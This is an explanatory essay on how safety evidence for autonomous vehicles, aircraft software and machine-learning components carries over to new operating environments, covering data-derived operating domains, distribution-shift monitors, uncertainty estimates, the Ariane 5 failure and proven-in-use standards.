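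If failures cluster, a long clean record may mean only that the car hasn't yet met the conditions that cause them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, in this case, more clean driving can eventually reduce the guaranteed confidence in an autonomous vehicle. For a simpler system that might contain no faults, confidence levels off instead. With 70% prior confidence that the system has no faults and 10% that its failures cluster, the guaranteed confidence can never exceed about 87.5%. A long record with a few isolated failures can support more confidence than one with no failures, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

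Software updates can also change the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues apply their two-city theorem to updates as well, replacing A with the old version and B with the new one. If the software and the city change together, the assessor has to add the doubts about each change. An assessor who is 95% sure that the update did no harm and 95% sure that the new city is no worse can guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true.

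Zhao and colleagues advise against relying on a decline in takeovers by human safety drivers as evidence that updates make the car safer. Some updates make a system worse, and a prediction from past data will not reflect this until failures start to appear. The takeover rate also depends on the safety drivers, who may pay less attention as the car improves.

### Choosing θ and φ

The most obvious objection to this approach is that θ and φ are matters of opinion. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini (2021) rejects a common view, which he summarises as "don't make up numbers!", that developers should concentrate on good design and testing. Strigini (2023) notes that many people accept safety as a low probability of accidents but feel uneasy about using another probability to express how uncertain they are about the first.

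A company that reuses its whole record from A without stating the numbers is still making a judgement, because it is acting as if φ were 1. The earlier table shows how much that matters. Stating φ = 0.99 lets others ask what justifies the other 1%. Existing rules for proven-in-use components raise a similar question but usually don't require a number.

The objection is stronger against the numbers in the example. A θ of 0.9 means being 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car causes a hundredth as many deaths as human drivers do. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries is only a twentyfold reduction, and other drivers' mistakes will cause some deaths however well a robotaxi drives.

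The method works almost as well with a less ambitious goal. If ε is a twentieth of the human rate instead of a hundredth, the mileage required in B at φ = 0.99 rises only from 19 million to 23 million. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises it much more, to 86 million. An assessor should therefore choose a less ambitious goal if they can be more confident about it.

Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to turn expert opinion into probabilities, and checking whether the conclusion changes across the range of values that experts could defend. In their 2025 paper, they suggest replacing single probabilities with ranges. These methods make a judgement easier to examine, but experts can still agree on a wrong number.

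Past results would be a better check. Bishop and colleagues (2024) propose studying how often safety claims have turned out to be false, and by how much. A robotaxi company could do the same for φ by recording its value before each launch and later comparing crash rates in the old and new cities. Deaths are too rare for this, so the company would have to use injury crashes and assume that the two risks rise and fall together. After a dozen launches, it would at least know whether it had been right about nine times in ten when it was 90% confident that a new city would be no worse.

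## Setting operating limits from data and checking them in use

The no-worse-than assumption compares two environments, so an operator can only use it if they know which one the system is in. A move from Phoenix to Boston is obvious, but flooding on a familiar street or worsening light in a clinic is easier to miss. A developer therefore needs a statement of the conditions in which the data apply, and a way to detect during use that the system has left them. Aviation engineers already write such statements for whole aircraft.

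### A flight envelope for a learned component

A flight envelope is the set of altitudes and airspeeds at which an aircraft has to work properly. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues assign part of a flight envelope to a learned component that works only during take-off. The component consists of a learned model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They give airspeed as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound.

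| Region | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| ODD of the learned model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |
| ODD of the component around it | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Take-offs that occur in service | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |

The model's ODD stops at sea level because the developers have too little data on take-offs from below it. The component has to recognise such a take-off and hand it to something else, such as conventional software. Nobody planned for the difference between the second and third rows. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement that they will discover in service. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to study the inputs that fall outside the limits, since some of them show that the limits are wrong.

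A check that altitude and speed are within range will miss a processing mistake that turns an out-of-range value into a permitted one, for example by changing 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet. A second, independent sensor can catch this mistake.

The other kind is harder to catch because it comes from a parameter that nobody listed, which in the example is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, the model gives the response that would suit Mach 0.225. The size of that gap is only illustrative, since the air would have to be about 190 °C to produce it. On a day 30 °C warmer than standard, Mach 0.3 would become about 0.28.

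With only altitude and Mach number listed as parameters, this is conditional shift, because the right output for the same altitude and Mach number depends on the weather. If the developers add temperature to the list, it becomes covariate shift, which a monitor can detect. But the monitor can't help them find the missing parameter. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if developers could detect inputs affected by a missing parameter during operation, they would already have included the relevant feature. The remaining protection is to check the outputs, which catches a wrong output only if it is also implausible.

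### Deriving the region from recorded data

Engineers can set limits by hand for two parameters, but this becomes difficult with many parameters that depend on one another. Separate ranges are not enough because they can include combinations absent from the data. If a car's record contains only dry nights and rainy days, the ranges cover both darkness and rain, although the car has never driven on a rainy night.

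Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to draw the region around the recorded data instead. They work at the German Aerospace Center. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured quantities, such as altitude and speed, and the method works as follows:

1. Merge records that differ by less than the sensors can resolve, so that repeated measurements of one state count once.
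2. Around each remaining record i, define an affinity α_i(x). It equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve.
3. Combine the affinities of all N records into one score for any new point x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

4. If some points are known to lie outside the region, narrow the curves nearest to them until their scores fall below a chosen limit.
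5. Accept x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ.

The formula in step 3 has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. A point with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two records scores 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. A point with an affinity of only 0.2 to each of ten records scores 0.89, which shows that a large number of fairly distant records can produce a high score. If the curves are too wide, adding records therefore expands the region beyond the data.

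To prevent this, Christensen and colleagues base the width of the curves on the typical gap between neighbouring records. Where records are dense, the width approaches √(ln N) times the median gap, where N is the number of records. For 600,000 records, that is about 3.7 times the median gap. Isolated records get narrower curves and so add little to the region.

A developer can use split conformal calibration to choose the threshold below which the method rejects a record. The developer sets aside some records, scores them and sorts the scores. With 999 such records and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 100th lowest score. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. This guarantee limits how often the method wrongly rejects valid records, but not how many invalid ones it accepts. It also requires new records to come from the same distribution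 as the old ones, so it no longer holds when the environment changes. A sudden rise in rejections, say from 10% to 30%, would still be a useful warning.

The main test used two early versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises turns. The correct ODDs for both were already known. Christensen and colleagues derived an ODD for each from recorded states, then tested it on a million points. They drew half the points evenly from the permitted ranges, slightly enlarged, and placed the other half near existing records.

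| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted points that were inside it (precision) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Points inside it that the method accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a point that it should have rejected, but it also rejected about half of the conditions in which the systems are supposed to work. This is consistent with the 10% tolerance because the tolerance applies to new records that resemble the old ones, and many test points lay in parts of the permitted range where no states had been recorded.

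Leaving those parts out is right if the ODD is meant to describe the evidence. But a collision-avoidance system that switches itself off in unusual encounters is of limited use to an airline. In practice, the developers can use the result to decide where to collect more data.

The method also handles holes in the data. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed every state in which two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. They compared their method with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the missing region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. This fell to 0.55% when they also gave the method the removed states as examples of what to exclude.

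Much simpler methods can do nearly as well. On artificial test regions, ranking points by their distance to the fifth-nearest record gave almost the same accuracy, and two standard density estimates did slightly better in two dimensions. Christensen and colleagues emphasise that their method gives the same answer whatever the order of the data, which makes it easier for a certification authority to check. They don't claim that it estimates density better than the simpler methods.

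More parameters make the problem harder. In an artificial test with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Calibrating the threshold largely corrected this, but a road scene has far more than five relevant parameters.

Christensen and colleagues state that the result shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If the aircraft often flew in conditions that the model handles badly, the derived ODD would include those conditions. They also haven't tested the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records. I would use the method to find gaps in a hand-written ODD, and test the system itself to decide what is safe.

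### Limits that people can describe

The axes of a derived ODD are still quantities that a person chose to record. This matters little for collision avoidance, where the software's inputs are a handful of numbers and the ODD uses the same ones. It matters more for a car that relies on camera images, because each image contains millions of numbers and the ODD summarises them in terms such as "night", "rain" and "urban road".

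Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that such terms describe the world as people see it and may have little to do with what a network responds to. They show a picture of street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. The picture contains nothing that a person writing an ODD would think to exclude. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain is hard for a network because it is hard for people. They think that adding ever more detail to the human description can create false confidence.

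The earlier cases support setting operating limits from data. Artificial fog tripled one driving model's collision rate and barely affected another's, so "no fog" would be a sensible limit for only one of them. In the chest X-ray study, the networks could distinguish between hospitals using almost any part of the image, but a limit such as "adult chest X-rays" would have covered every hospital in that study.

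Ryan and McDermid suggest starting with a human description and then examining the trained model to find its real limits. Engineers would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they could not deal with it more effectively elsewhere in the system. Translating the findings back into terms a safety engineer can use is difficult, and Ryan and McDermid say they don't know whether it is feasible. Retraining may also move the limits, so engineers would have to repeat the work after each significant update.

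The ODD will probably still need to be written in human terms. An operator deciding whether to send cars out tonight can look up whether rain is likely, but not whether the streets will contain patterns that confuse the detector. The objection is a good reason to treat the written ODD as a first filter and to add checks based on the network's own inputs.

### How well a test suite matches the target domain

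No boundary shows how often each condition occurs inside it. The German method counts the repeated records it merges, but doesn't use the count to draw the region. The failure rate in use depends on how often each condition occurs, so a developer also wants to know whether the test scenarios occur in roughly the same proportions as in the TOD.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure the mismatch with total variation distance, described earlier. The developer can find the exact proportions in the test suite by counting, but must estimate those in the TOD from limited observations. When observations are few, the prior affects the estimates, so in their 2025 paper they use a set of priors, an approach called imprecise probability, and report the range of results.

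Suppose, for example, that a coin lands heads 5 times in 12 flips. A prior worth three imaginary heads and three imaginary tails gives an estimated probability of heads of 8/18, or 0.44. If the assessor specifies only that each imaginary count is between two and four, the estimate can be anywhere from 7/18 to 9/18, or 0.39 to 0.50. (The paper gives the upper end as 0.48, apparently by mistake.) With 100 times as many flips and the same share of heads, the range would narrow to between 0.416 and 0.418.

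The same calculation works for the two cities. Suppose 5% of the scenarios in the test suite are rainy, as in city A, and 20 of the first 50 scenarios recorded in city B are rainy. Local experts estimate that between 10% and 50% of scenarios in city B are rainy, and the assessor gives their opinion the weight of 20 recorded scenarios. The estimated share of rainy scenarios in city B is then between 31% and 43%, and the distance between the test suite and city B is between 0.26 and 0.38. After 5,000 recorded scenarios, if 40% of them were rainy, both ends of the distance interval would be very close to 0.35.

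A wide interval shows that the answer still depends on opinion and that more observations from B would help. But the interval covers only the choice of prior, not the chance that those 50 scenarios were unusually wet or dry, which by itself leaves the share of rain anywhere from about 27% to 54%. An assessor who needs a safe limit on the mismatch should include both sources of uncertainty.

The paper's driving example is less informative than it looks. It divides driving into 32 categories by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. The suite's 1,600 scenarios deliberately include extra night driving, bad weather and other difficult conditions. The prior has the weight of 5 to 20 observations. The resulting distance is between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude from this that the suite is highly representative.

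Those values are almost exactly what the formula gives if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios also serve as the observations of the TOD. The two distributions then agree by construction, and only the prior pulls them apart:

distance = n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600) × distance between the prior and the suite

Here n₀ is the weight of the prior. The distance between the prior and the suite, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.37, a large mismatch. The method is sound, but it needs observations of the target domain that are independent of the suite. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that in practice the observations and the suite often come from the same limited data, and they plan to address this in later work.

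### Comparing live inputs with the training data

Limits set before launch help only if somebody notices when the system crosses them. Waymo's weather limits rely on forecasts, which describe the area rather than what the cameras see. A run-time monitor can check the inputs themselves, continuously and without labels.

*SafeML*, a well-known method of this kind by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, stores the distribution of each input feature during training. In use, a monitor collects a batch of new inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. The system continues if the distance is small, but switches to a fallback or asks a person to take over if it is large. If there are too few inputs to decide, the monitor collects more.

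One of the distances they use is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each possible value of a feature, it compares the share of training inputs below that value with the share of new inputs below it, and takes the largest difference. If 10% of training images but 60% of tonight's images are darker than a certain level, the distance is at least 0.5.

Aslansefat and colleagues also use such distances to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. In one of their tests, each of two classes occupies a pair of opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them. A linear classifier scored as low as 51%, about the same as guessing. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave an estimated accuracy of 77%, and another distance gave 99%. For classifiers that could learn the pattern, estimates from the same two distances were within about seven percentage points of the lowest true accuracy.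 A model can perform poorly on data that look just like its training data, and comparing distributions does not reliably reveal this.

The opposite error is also possible, because a robust model may cope well with inputs that look very different, as the policies trained on NOMAD's generated traffic did in Singapore. Aslansefat and colleagues recognise that this makes their distances less useful.

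Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on German traffic signs in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*. Their network had a validation accuracy of 99.6%, but only about 64% on a test set in which they had corrupted many of the images. Comparing individual pixels separated good and bad images poorly, so they compared features from the network's last layer instead. This partly answers the objection about human terms, because the monitor works with quantities that the network itself uses. The monitor can't help when the network confuses two things completely. For example, if street art produces the same features as a bus, the monitor will treat it as a familiar bus.

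The original method uses a fixed distance threshold to decide when to stop relying on the model, and this threshold proved hard to choose. Farhad and colleagues replaced it with a graded estimate of inaccuracy, which they calibrated on images with artificial fog and frost. For a required accuracy of 60%, the fixed Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rejected 89 batches, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97 that should have been rejected. The graded estimate rejected 139, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15.

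Results were worse for kinds of corruption absent from the calibration. With frost and snow, 7 of the 14 batches that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected were acceptable, and it missed three bad ones. With two kinds of blur it missed none, but 5 of its 13 rejections were wrong. These results understate the difficulty for a safety claim, because the tests counted a batch as bad only if the network got more than half of it wrong. A monitor tuned to find such batches could easily miss a rise in errors from 1% to 5%.

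The monitor is also slow. Farhad and colleagues used batches of 50 images, so a car that passes a new sign every 200 metres would drive 10 kilometres before completing a batch. That delay might be acceptable for a gradual change of season, but it is far too long for a flooded road.

### A robot that estimates its own uncertainty

A faster alternative is to have the model estimate its uncertainty about each input as it arrives. The estimate is useful for safety only if it is high where the model is likely to be wrong. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested this on a robot arm learning to plug a USB connector into a computer's motherboard.

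The robot learned by trial and error, so it sometimes proposed actions that could damage something. Before each action, a second network estimated the risk that the action would lead to an unsafe event, such as excessive force, and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeded a threshold, a recovery program moved the arm somewhere safer. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds beforehand, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs.

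The second network's output describes a distribution over possible risk values, and its epistemic uncertainty is

β / (ν × (α − 1))

where ν reflects how much evidence supports the central estimate, and α and β describe the spread of the data around it. Training penalises the network for claiming strong evidence when its prediction turns out wrong. The whole calculation takes 2.6 milliseconds. A common alternative, which trains several networks and measures how much they disagree, took 8.2.

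Average uncertainty fell with each increase in relevant training data. Shithil and Liu trained the network on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one region where insertions failed, and tested each version on the same 50 new recordings.

The check also helped during learning. Over a three-hour training session, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events with the uncertainty check and 32 without it. The trained robot then succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 66% without the check. Each average covers only three sessions, but the difference is large compared with the variation between sessions.

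Performance under distribution shift was less reassuring. Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, then measured how many unsafe and safe runs the two versions identified correctly:

| Conditions | Version | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Risk only | 52% | 80% |
| Familiar | Risk and uncertainty | 82% | 86% |
| Shifted | Risk only | 54% | 64% |
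| Shifted | Risk and uncertainty | 57% | 91% |

In familiar conditions, the version with uncertainty found far more of the unsafe runs. After the shift it found only slightly more, and its main advantage was fewer false alarms. Adding a second reason to raise an alarm can't by itself reduce false alarms, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

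More importantly, the full system missed 43% of unsafe runs after the shift, presumably because the network estimated both low risk and low uncertainty in those runs. In a simulated task that involved moving a nut onto a peg, the system missed 52% of unsafe runs under shifted conditions.

The model's uncertainty rose where data were thin, which made the robot safer, but it was a poor guide to many of the errors that the shift caused. The uncertainty estimates had an excellent AUC, 0.92 in familiar conditions and 0.94 under shift, so a developer who saw only those scores might expect the monitor to catch most failures in a new environment. Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee safety.

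### When the inputs look the same

Some changes can't be detected by monitoring a system's inputs. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with a prevalence shift in selective prediction, where a system answers only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains. The system's coverage is the share of requests it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are correct.

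A developer can certify the precision with labelled data. The system answers only requests whose confidence score passes a cut-off, and the developer looks for a cut-off that keeps an upper confidence bound on the error rate below the target, here 10%. The certificate is valid only if later requests follow the same distribution as the labelled ones.

The shift experiments used written requests to a digital assistant and involved no physical system. The model sorted each request by what the user wanted. Some requests were out of scope because the assistant had no function for them. Priye and colleagues first made out-of-scope requests more common, then turned some of the model's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

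| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Keep the old cut-off | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with the exact new proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recalibrate with fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
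| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | Recalibrate with fresh labels | no certificate | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the prevalence shift, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the system should refuse the 30% of requests that are out of scope. Reweighting also contributes, because it discards old records until the remaining ones match the new proportions. If 6.25% of the labelled requests were out of scope, as in the study's usual data, matching a 30% share would leave only about a fifth of the records, and having fewer records makes a certificate harder to obtain.

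The third row shows a risk of estimating the new proportions. Coverage was higher, but precision was below the 90% target. A hospital that adjusts a sepsis model for its own patients usually faces this risk because it has only an estimate of its sepsis rate.

In the last two rows, the distribution of requests is the same before and after the change, so every importance weight equals 1, reweighting has no effect, and SafeML would find no difference between old and new inputs. Fresh labels revealed the problem, and at the 10% level they showed that the system could no longer be certified at all. Abstaining from every request is the correct response in that case, though it leaves the operator without a working system.

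Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that received labels for 5% of requests and checked for changes at 40 points. When 2.5% of confident correct answers became wrong, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Such a monitor raises an alarm only after the system has given many wrong answers.

Detection is slow mostly because it requires a large sample. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single check with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 540 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If people label 5% of the traffic, the system will have handled nearly 11,000 requests by then and made about 270 more errors than it would have at the old rate. Checking repeatedly takes even more labels, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

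### What input monitoring can and cannot replace

Whether an operator can manage without new labels depends on what has changed:

| Change | Can input monitoring detect it? | What a new performance claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions occur in new proportions | Yes, with enough inputs | The new proportions and the old labelled results |
| One class becomes more common | Often, if the classes look different | A good estimate of the new prevalence |
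| An unseen condition appears | Only if it changes the monitored features | Labels from that condition |
| The right answer changes and the inputs do not | No | Fresh labels |
| The model was always weak on some familiar inputs | No | More labels for those inputs |

Even in the first two rows, the monitor detects only changes in the inputs. The operator still has to assume that the old labels are correct in the new environment, and a small labelled sample is the only direct way to check.

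That sample should include randomly chosen cases in which the system's confidence was high. The robot's missed failures raised no alarm, so labelling only the cases that raised one would never have found them, even though alarm cases contain more errors.

A developer needs far more labels when the system's true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that a developer needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision if the true error rate is 5%. Certifying fifty conditions separately at that error rate takes 450 answers per condition, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the 10% limit, it takes 13,407 per condition. A developer who splits an ODD into many conditions should therefore expect to certify only those in which the system performs well above the requirement.

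Labels also take time to arrive. A hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, and an eye specialist can grade a photograph soon after a nurse takes it. In driving, the most important label is whether the car failed, and failures are rare. At one failure in 100,000 scenarios, an operator would need about a million scenarios to have a good chance of noticing that the rate had doubled, and the cars would have failed about 20 times by then. The operator therefore has to find the problem earlier, through staged tests or more frequent events such as hard braking. If it relies on those events, it needs evidence that they rise and fall with the failures.

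## Reusing past evidence in standards and safety cases

Staged tests can expose a problem early, but only if someone thinks the new environment needs testing. Engineers on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the software shut down about 30 seconds after lift-off, and the rocket broke up. The software involved no machine learning, so investigators could trace the failure to one wrong assumption about the environment.

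### Ariane 5 flight 501

The board of inquiry's report, Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, sets out the chain of events. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. One of its functions aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running let the launch team resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature.

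The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value stayed below that limit on Ariane 4's path but exceeded it on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The computer treated this as a fault and shut down. Its backup, which ran identical software, had done the same a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

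### Why a good record gave false assurance

Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three in range. One of the three, the velocity value, stayed in range on Ariane 4 but went out of range on Ariane 5.

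No number of Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the mistake, because Ariane 4's trajectory could not produce a large enough value. Ariane 5's trajectory was an unseen condition, and when investigators later simulated the actual flight, the software failed in the same way.

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier tested the system beyond the physical conditions expected on Ariane 5 but did not test it on that trajectory. In 1992, the team also decided to simulate the unit in tests of the whole flight control system, partly because it considered the real one fully qualified. Lions saw "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. In its public statement, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency acknowledged that the tests were "not sufficiently representative".

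The board presumed that the team had kept the unneeded function because it seemed unwise to change software that worked. That is usually sensible, since changing software makes its past record weaker evidence of how it will perform. But leaving the software unchanged does not make that record apply to a new environment.

A ground test with simulated accelerations from the new path would have exposed the fault. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values their software handles, put trajectory data in specifications and make restrictions on use explicit. These recommendations are harder to follow for a learned model, because an engineer can find a 16-bit limit by reading the code but can't find out that way how much rain a neural network can handle.

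### What "proven in use" requires

Some safety standards formally allow engineers to rely on past use, as Ariane 5's engineers did informally. The standards call this a proven-in-use argument: a component is judged safe because it has operated long enough without dangerous failure. IEC 61508, the electronic safety standard, accepts such an argument in place of some of its rules for avoiding design faults.

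An article on "proven in use" arguments from Omron, a maker of industrial automation equipment, reproduces an official explanation from 2005, under which the earlier conditions of use must be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" the new ones. If they differ at all, the applicant must use analysis and testing to show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough. The argument covers only the component functions that meet the requirements, and it cannot replace the calculation of random hardware failures.

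*Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from the industry group The 61508 Association, calls these requirements very demanding. Its minimum evidence includes recorded hours of use, a system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a history of software revisions and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". The end user, such as the company running a chemical plant, may ask a supplier to do the assessment but keeps overall responsibility. *Prior use*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, covers a related concept and asks for data from "very similar applications". All these phrases leave the assessor to decide how similar the applications must be.

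*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives an invented example of how that decision can go wrong. A company has sold 100 temperature sensors, which have run for half a million hours without a failure. They normally work at about 100 °C. If the temperature spikes to 500 °C, the plant shuts down and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's plant routinely reaches 500 °C for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification covers both uses, so an assessor accepts them as sufficiently similar.

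The new sensors contain a replacement chip that reports more errors in the heat. The software can record four simultaneous errors twice, but the third time its memory overflows and the sensor fails. In the old plants, a restart always came before the third time. The sensor in the new plant fails about every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as the lowest of the standard's four safety levels allows.

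Ladkin concludes that the inputs must have the same distribution in both environments. That requirement is stricter than necessary when reweighting works, and no two cities could meet it. But reweighting the sensor's record by temperature would have missed this fault, which depended on how long the sensor ran between restarts. An assessor who accepts less than identical conditions therefore needs some understanding of how the system could fail.

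Ladkin also requires perfect failure detection and enough operating hours. The lowest safety level allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and he says 300,000 failure-free hours are enough for 90% confidence and 460,000 for 95%. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours give 95% confidence and 460,000 give 99%. The next level up needs ten times as many hours.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, accepts past use as evidence if the conditions are identical or have "a very high degree of commonality". Its most demanding level requires about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, which is enough to show, with 70% confidence, that the incident rate is below one per billion hours. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* criticizes the standard for giving little justification for its numbers.

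At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to about 18 million hours, or 1.5% of that requirement. Those miles were also driven on several versions of the software. A proven-in-use argument is therefore not feasible for a whole driving system at that level, even if every city were the same.

### How other rules treat a change of environment

Most newer rules for autonomous or learned systems require the developer to define the conditions of use and show that the evidence fits them, rather than setting a number of hours.

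| Rule | How similar the conditions must be | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, proven in use | The same or sufficiently close, with analysis and tests for any difference | The end user, often with an assessor |
| ISO 26262, proven in use | Identical or with very high commonality | The manufacturer, then an independent reviewer |
| European rail rules on reference systems | Similar functions, interfaces, operation and surroundings | The company proposing the change, then an independent assessment body |
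| UL 4600, for autonomous products | No fixed test; the safety case must cover the declared ODD | The developer, then an independent assessor |
| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | No fixed test; the remaining risk must be acceptable in the intended conditions | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | The data must suit the intended inputs and safety requirements | The developer |
| EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation | The data must represent the ODD, and a reused model's old and new ODDs must be compatible | EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency |

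ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any broken part or software bug. Burton and Herd explain that these hazards come from weaknesses that certain conditions expose, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from a camera. The developer tries to find these conditions, make the system safe in the known ones and show that few unknown ones remain. A new city may contain different conditions, so the developer cannot rely on the earlier search alone. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same approach to machine-learning components.

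IEC 61508 is also changing. A 2025 draft of its software part, from Britain's standards body BSI, sorts software commonly called AI into three technology classes and refers readers to separate documents on AI and functional safety.

The rail principle "globally at least equivalent" compares risks, unlike proven in use. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces or resembles. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest using it to set targets for learned systems by comparing them with conventional systems or human performance.

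This comparison adjusts to the environment, because a robotaxi in a rainy city would have to match people driving in that city. But "globally" allows good performance in one condition to offset bad performance in another. Suppose human drivers fail in 5 × 10⁻⁵ of scenarios in both dry and wet weather. The car in the earlier two-city example would pass in city B because it fails in 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of scenarios there, even though it fails twice as often as people do in rain.

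### Is current practice all or nothing?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize practice as often all or nothing, and IEC 61508 partly supports this criticism. Under its rule, all of the recorded hours count if the applicant can justify the difference in conditions, and otherwise none do. The rule doesn't allow partial credit, such as counting 1,000 winter scenarios as 160 summer ones.

The charge is less fair when applied to a whole assessment, because a change of environment can invalidate one kind of evidence and leave another valid. In Ladkin's example, the company separates the sensor's main program from the faulty error log. It can no longer rely on the half-million hours, but it can reuse its mathematical proofs that the main program meets its specification. IEC 61508 also has a separate route, based on analysis and testing, for previously developed software with no recorded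 history.

An all-or-nothing rule also has some merit. If partial credit is allowed, a manufacturer with a doubtful record has a reason to argue for as much credit as possible, and an assessor may struggle to justify 50% rather than 70%. An all-or-nothing rule gives the manufacturer a reason to test in the new environment instead. But an assessor with only two options may accept a record with a serious gap because rejecting all of it seems wasteful.

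### Where doubt enters a safety case

A safety case can keep the old evidence and record the doubt next to the claim it affects. Burton and Herd use a method by Hawkins and colleagues that separates the argument for safety from the argument for having confidence in it. Doubt can enter at three kinds of point:

- **Asserted context** is the description of where and how the system will be used. It is wrong if the developers expect light rain and the city gets downpours.
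- **Asserted evidence**, which Burton and Herd call the asserted solution, is a claim that results are sound and relevant. It fails if the people who labelled the test images overlooked some of the pedestrians.
- **Asserted inference** is the step from the evidence to the claim. It fails if good results on dry streets don't imply good results on wet ones.

At each point, the developer gives reasons to believe the assertion, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are tolerable.

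Burton and Herd also rank uncertainty in four levels. The first is chance variation, and the second is statistical confidence. The third is whether the evidence is complete and valid, and the fourth is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to assign probabilities to it. A million test images can make a confidence interval very narrow, but that reduces only second-level uncertainty. If all the images come from dry streets, they don't reduce the third-level uncertainty about rain.

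They apply this to a pedestrian detector and find that even its task is hard to define, because no list of images covers everything that counts as a pedestrian. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. This could also help when the car is used in a different city. A person hidden behind an umbrella may not look like the pedestrians in the training data, but the car would only have to recognise that something is in the way.

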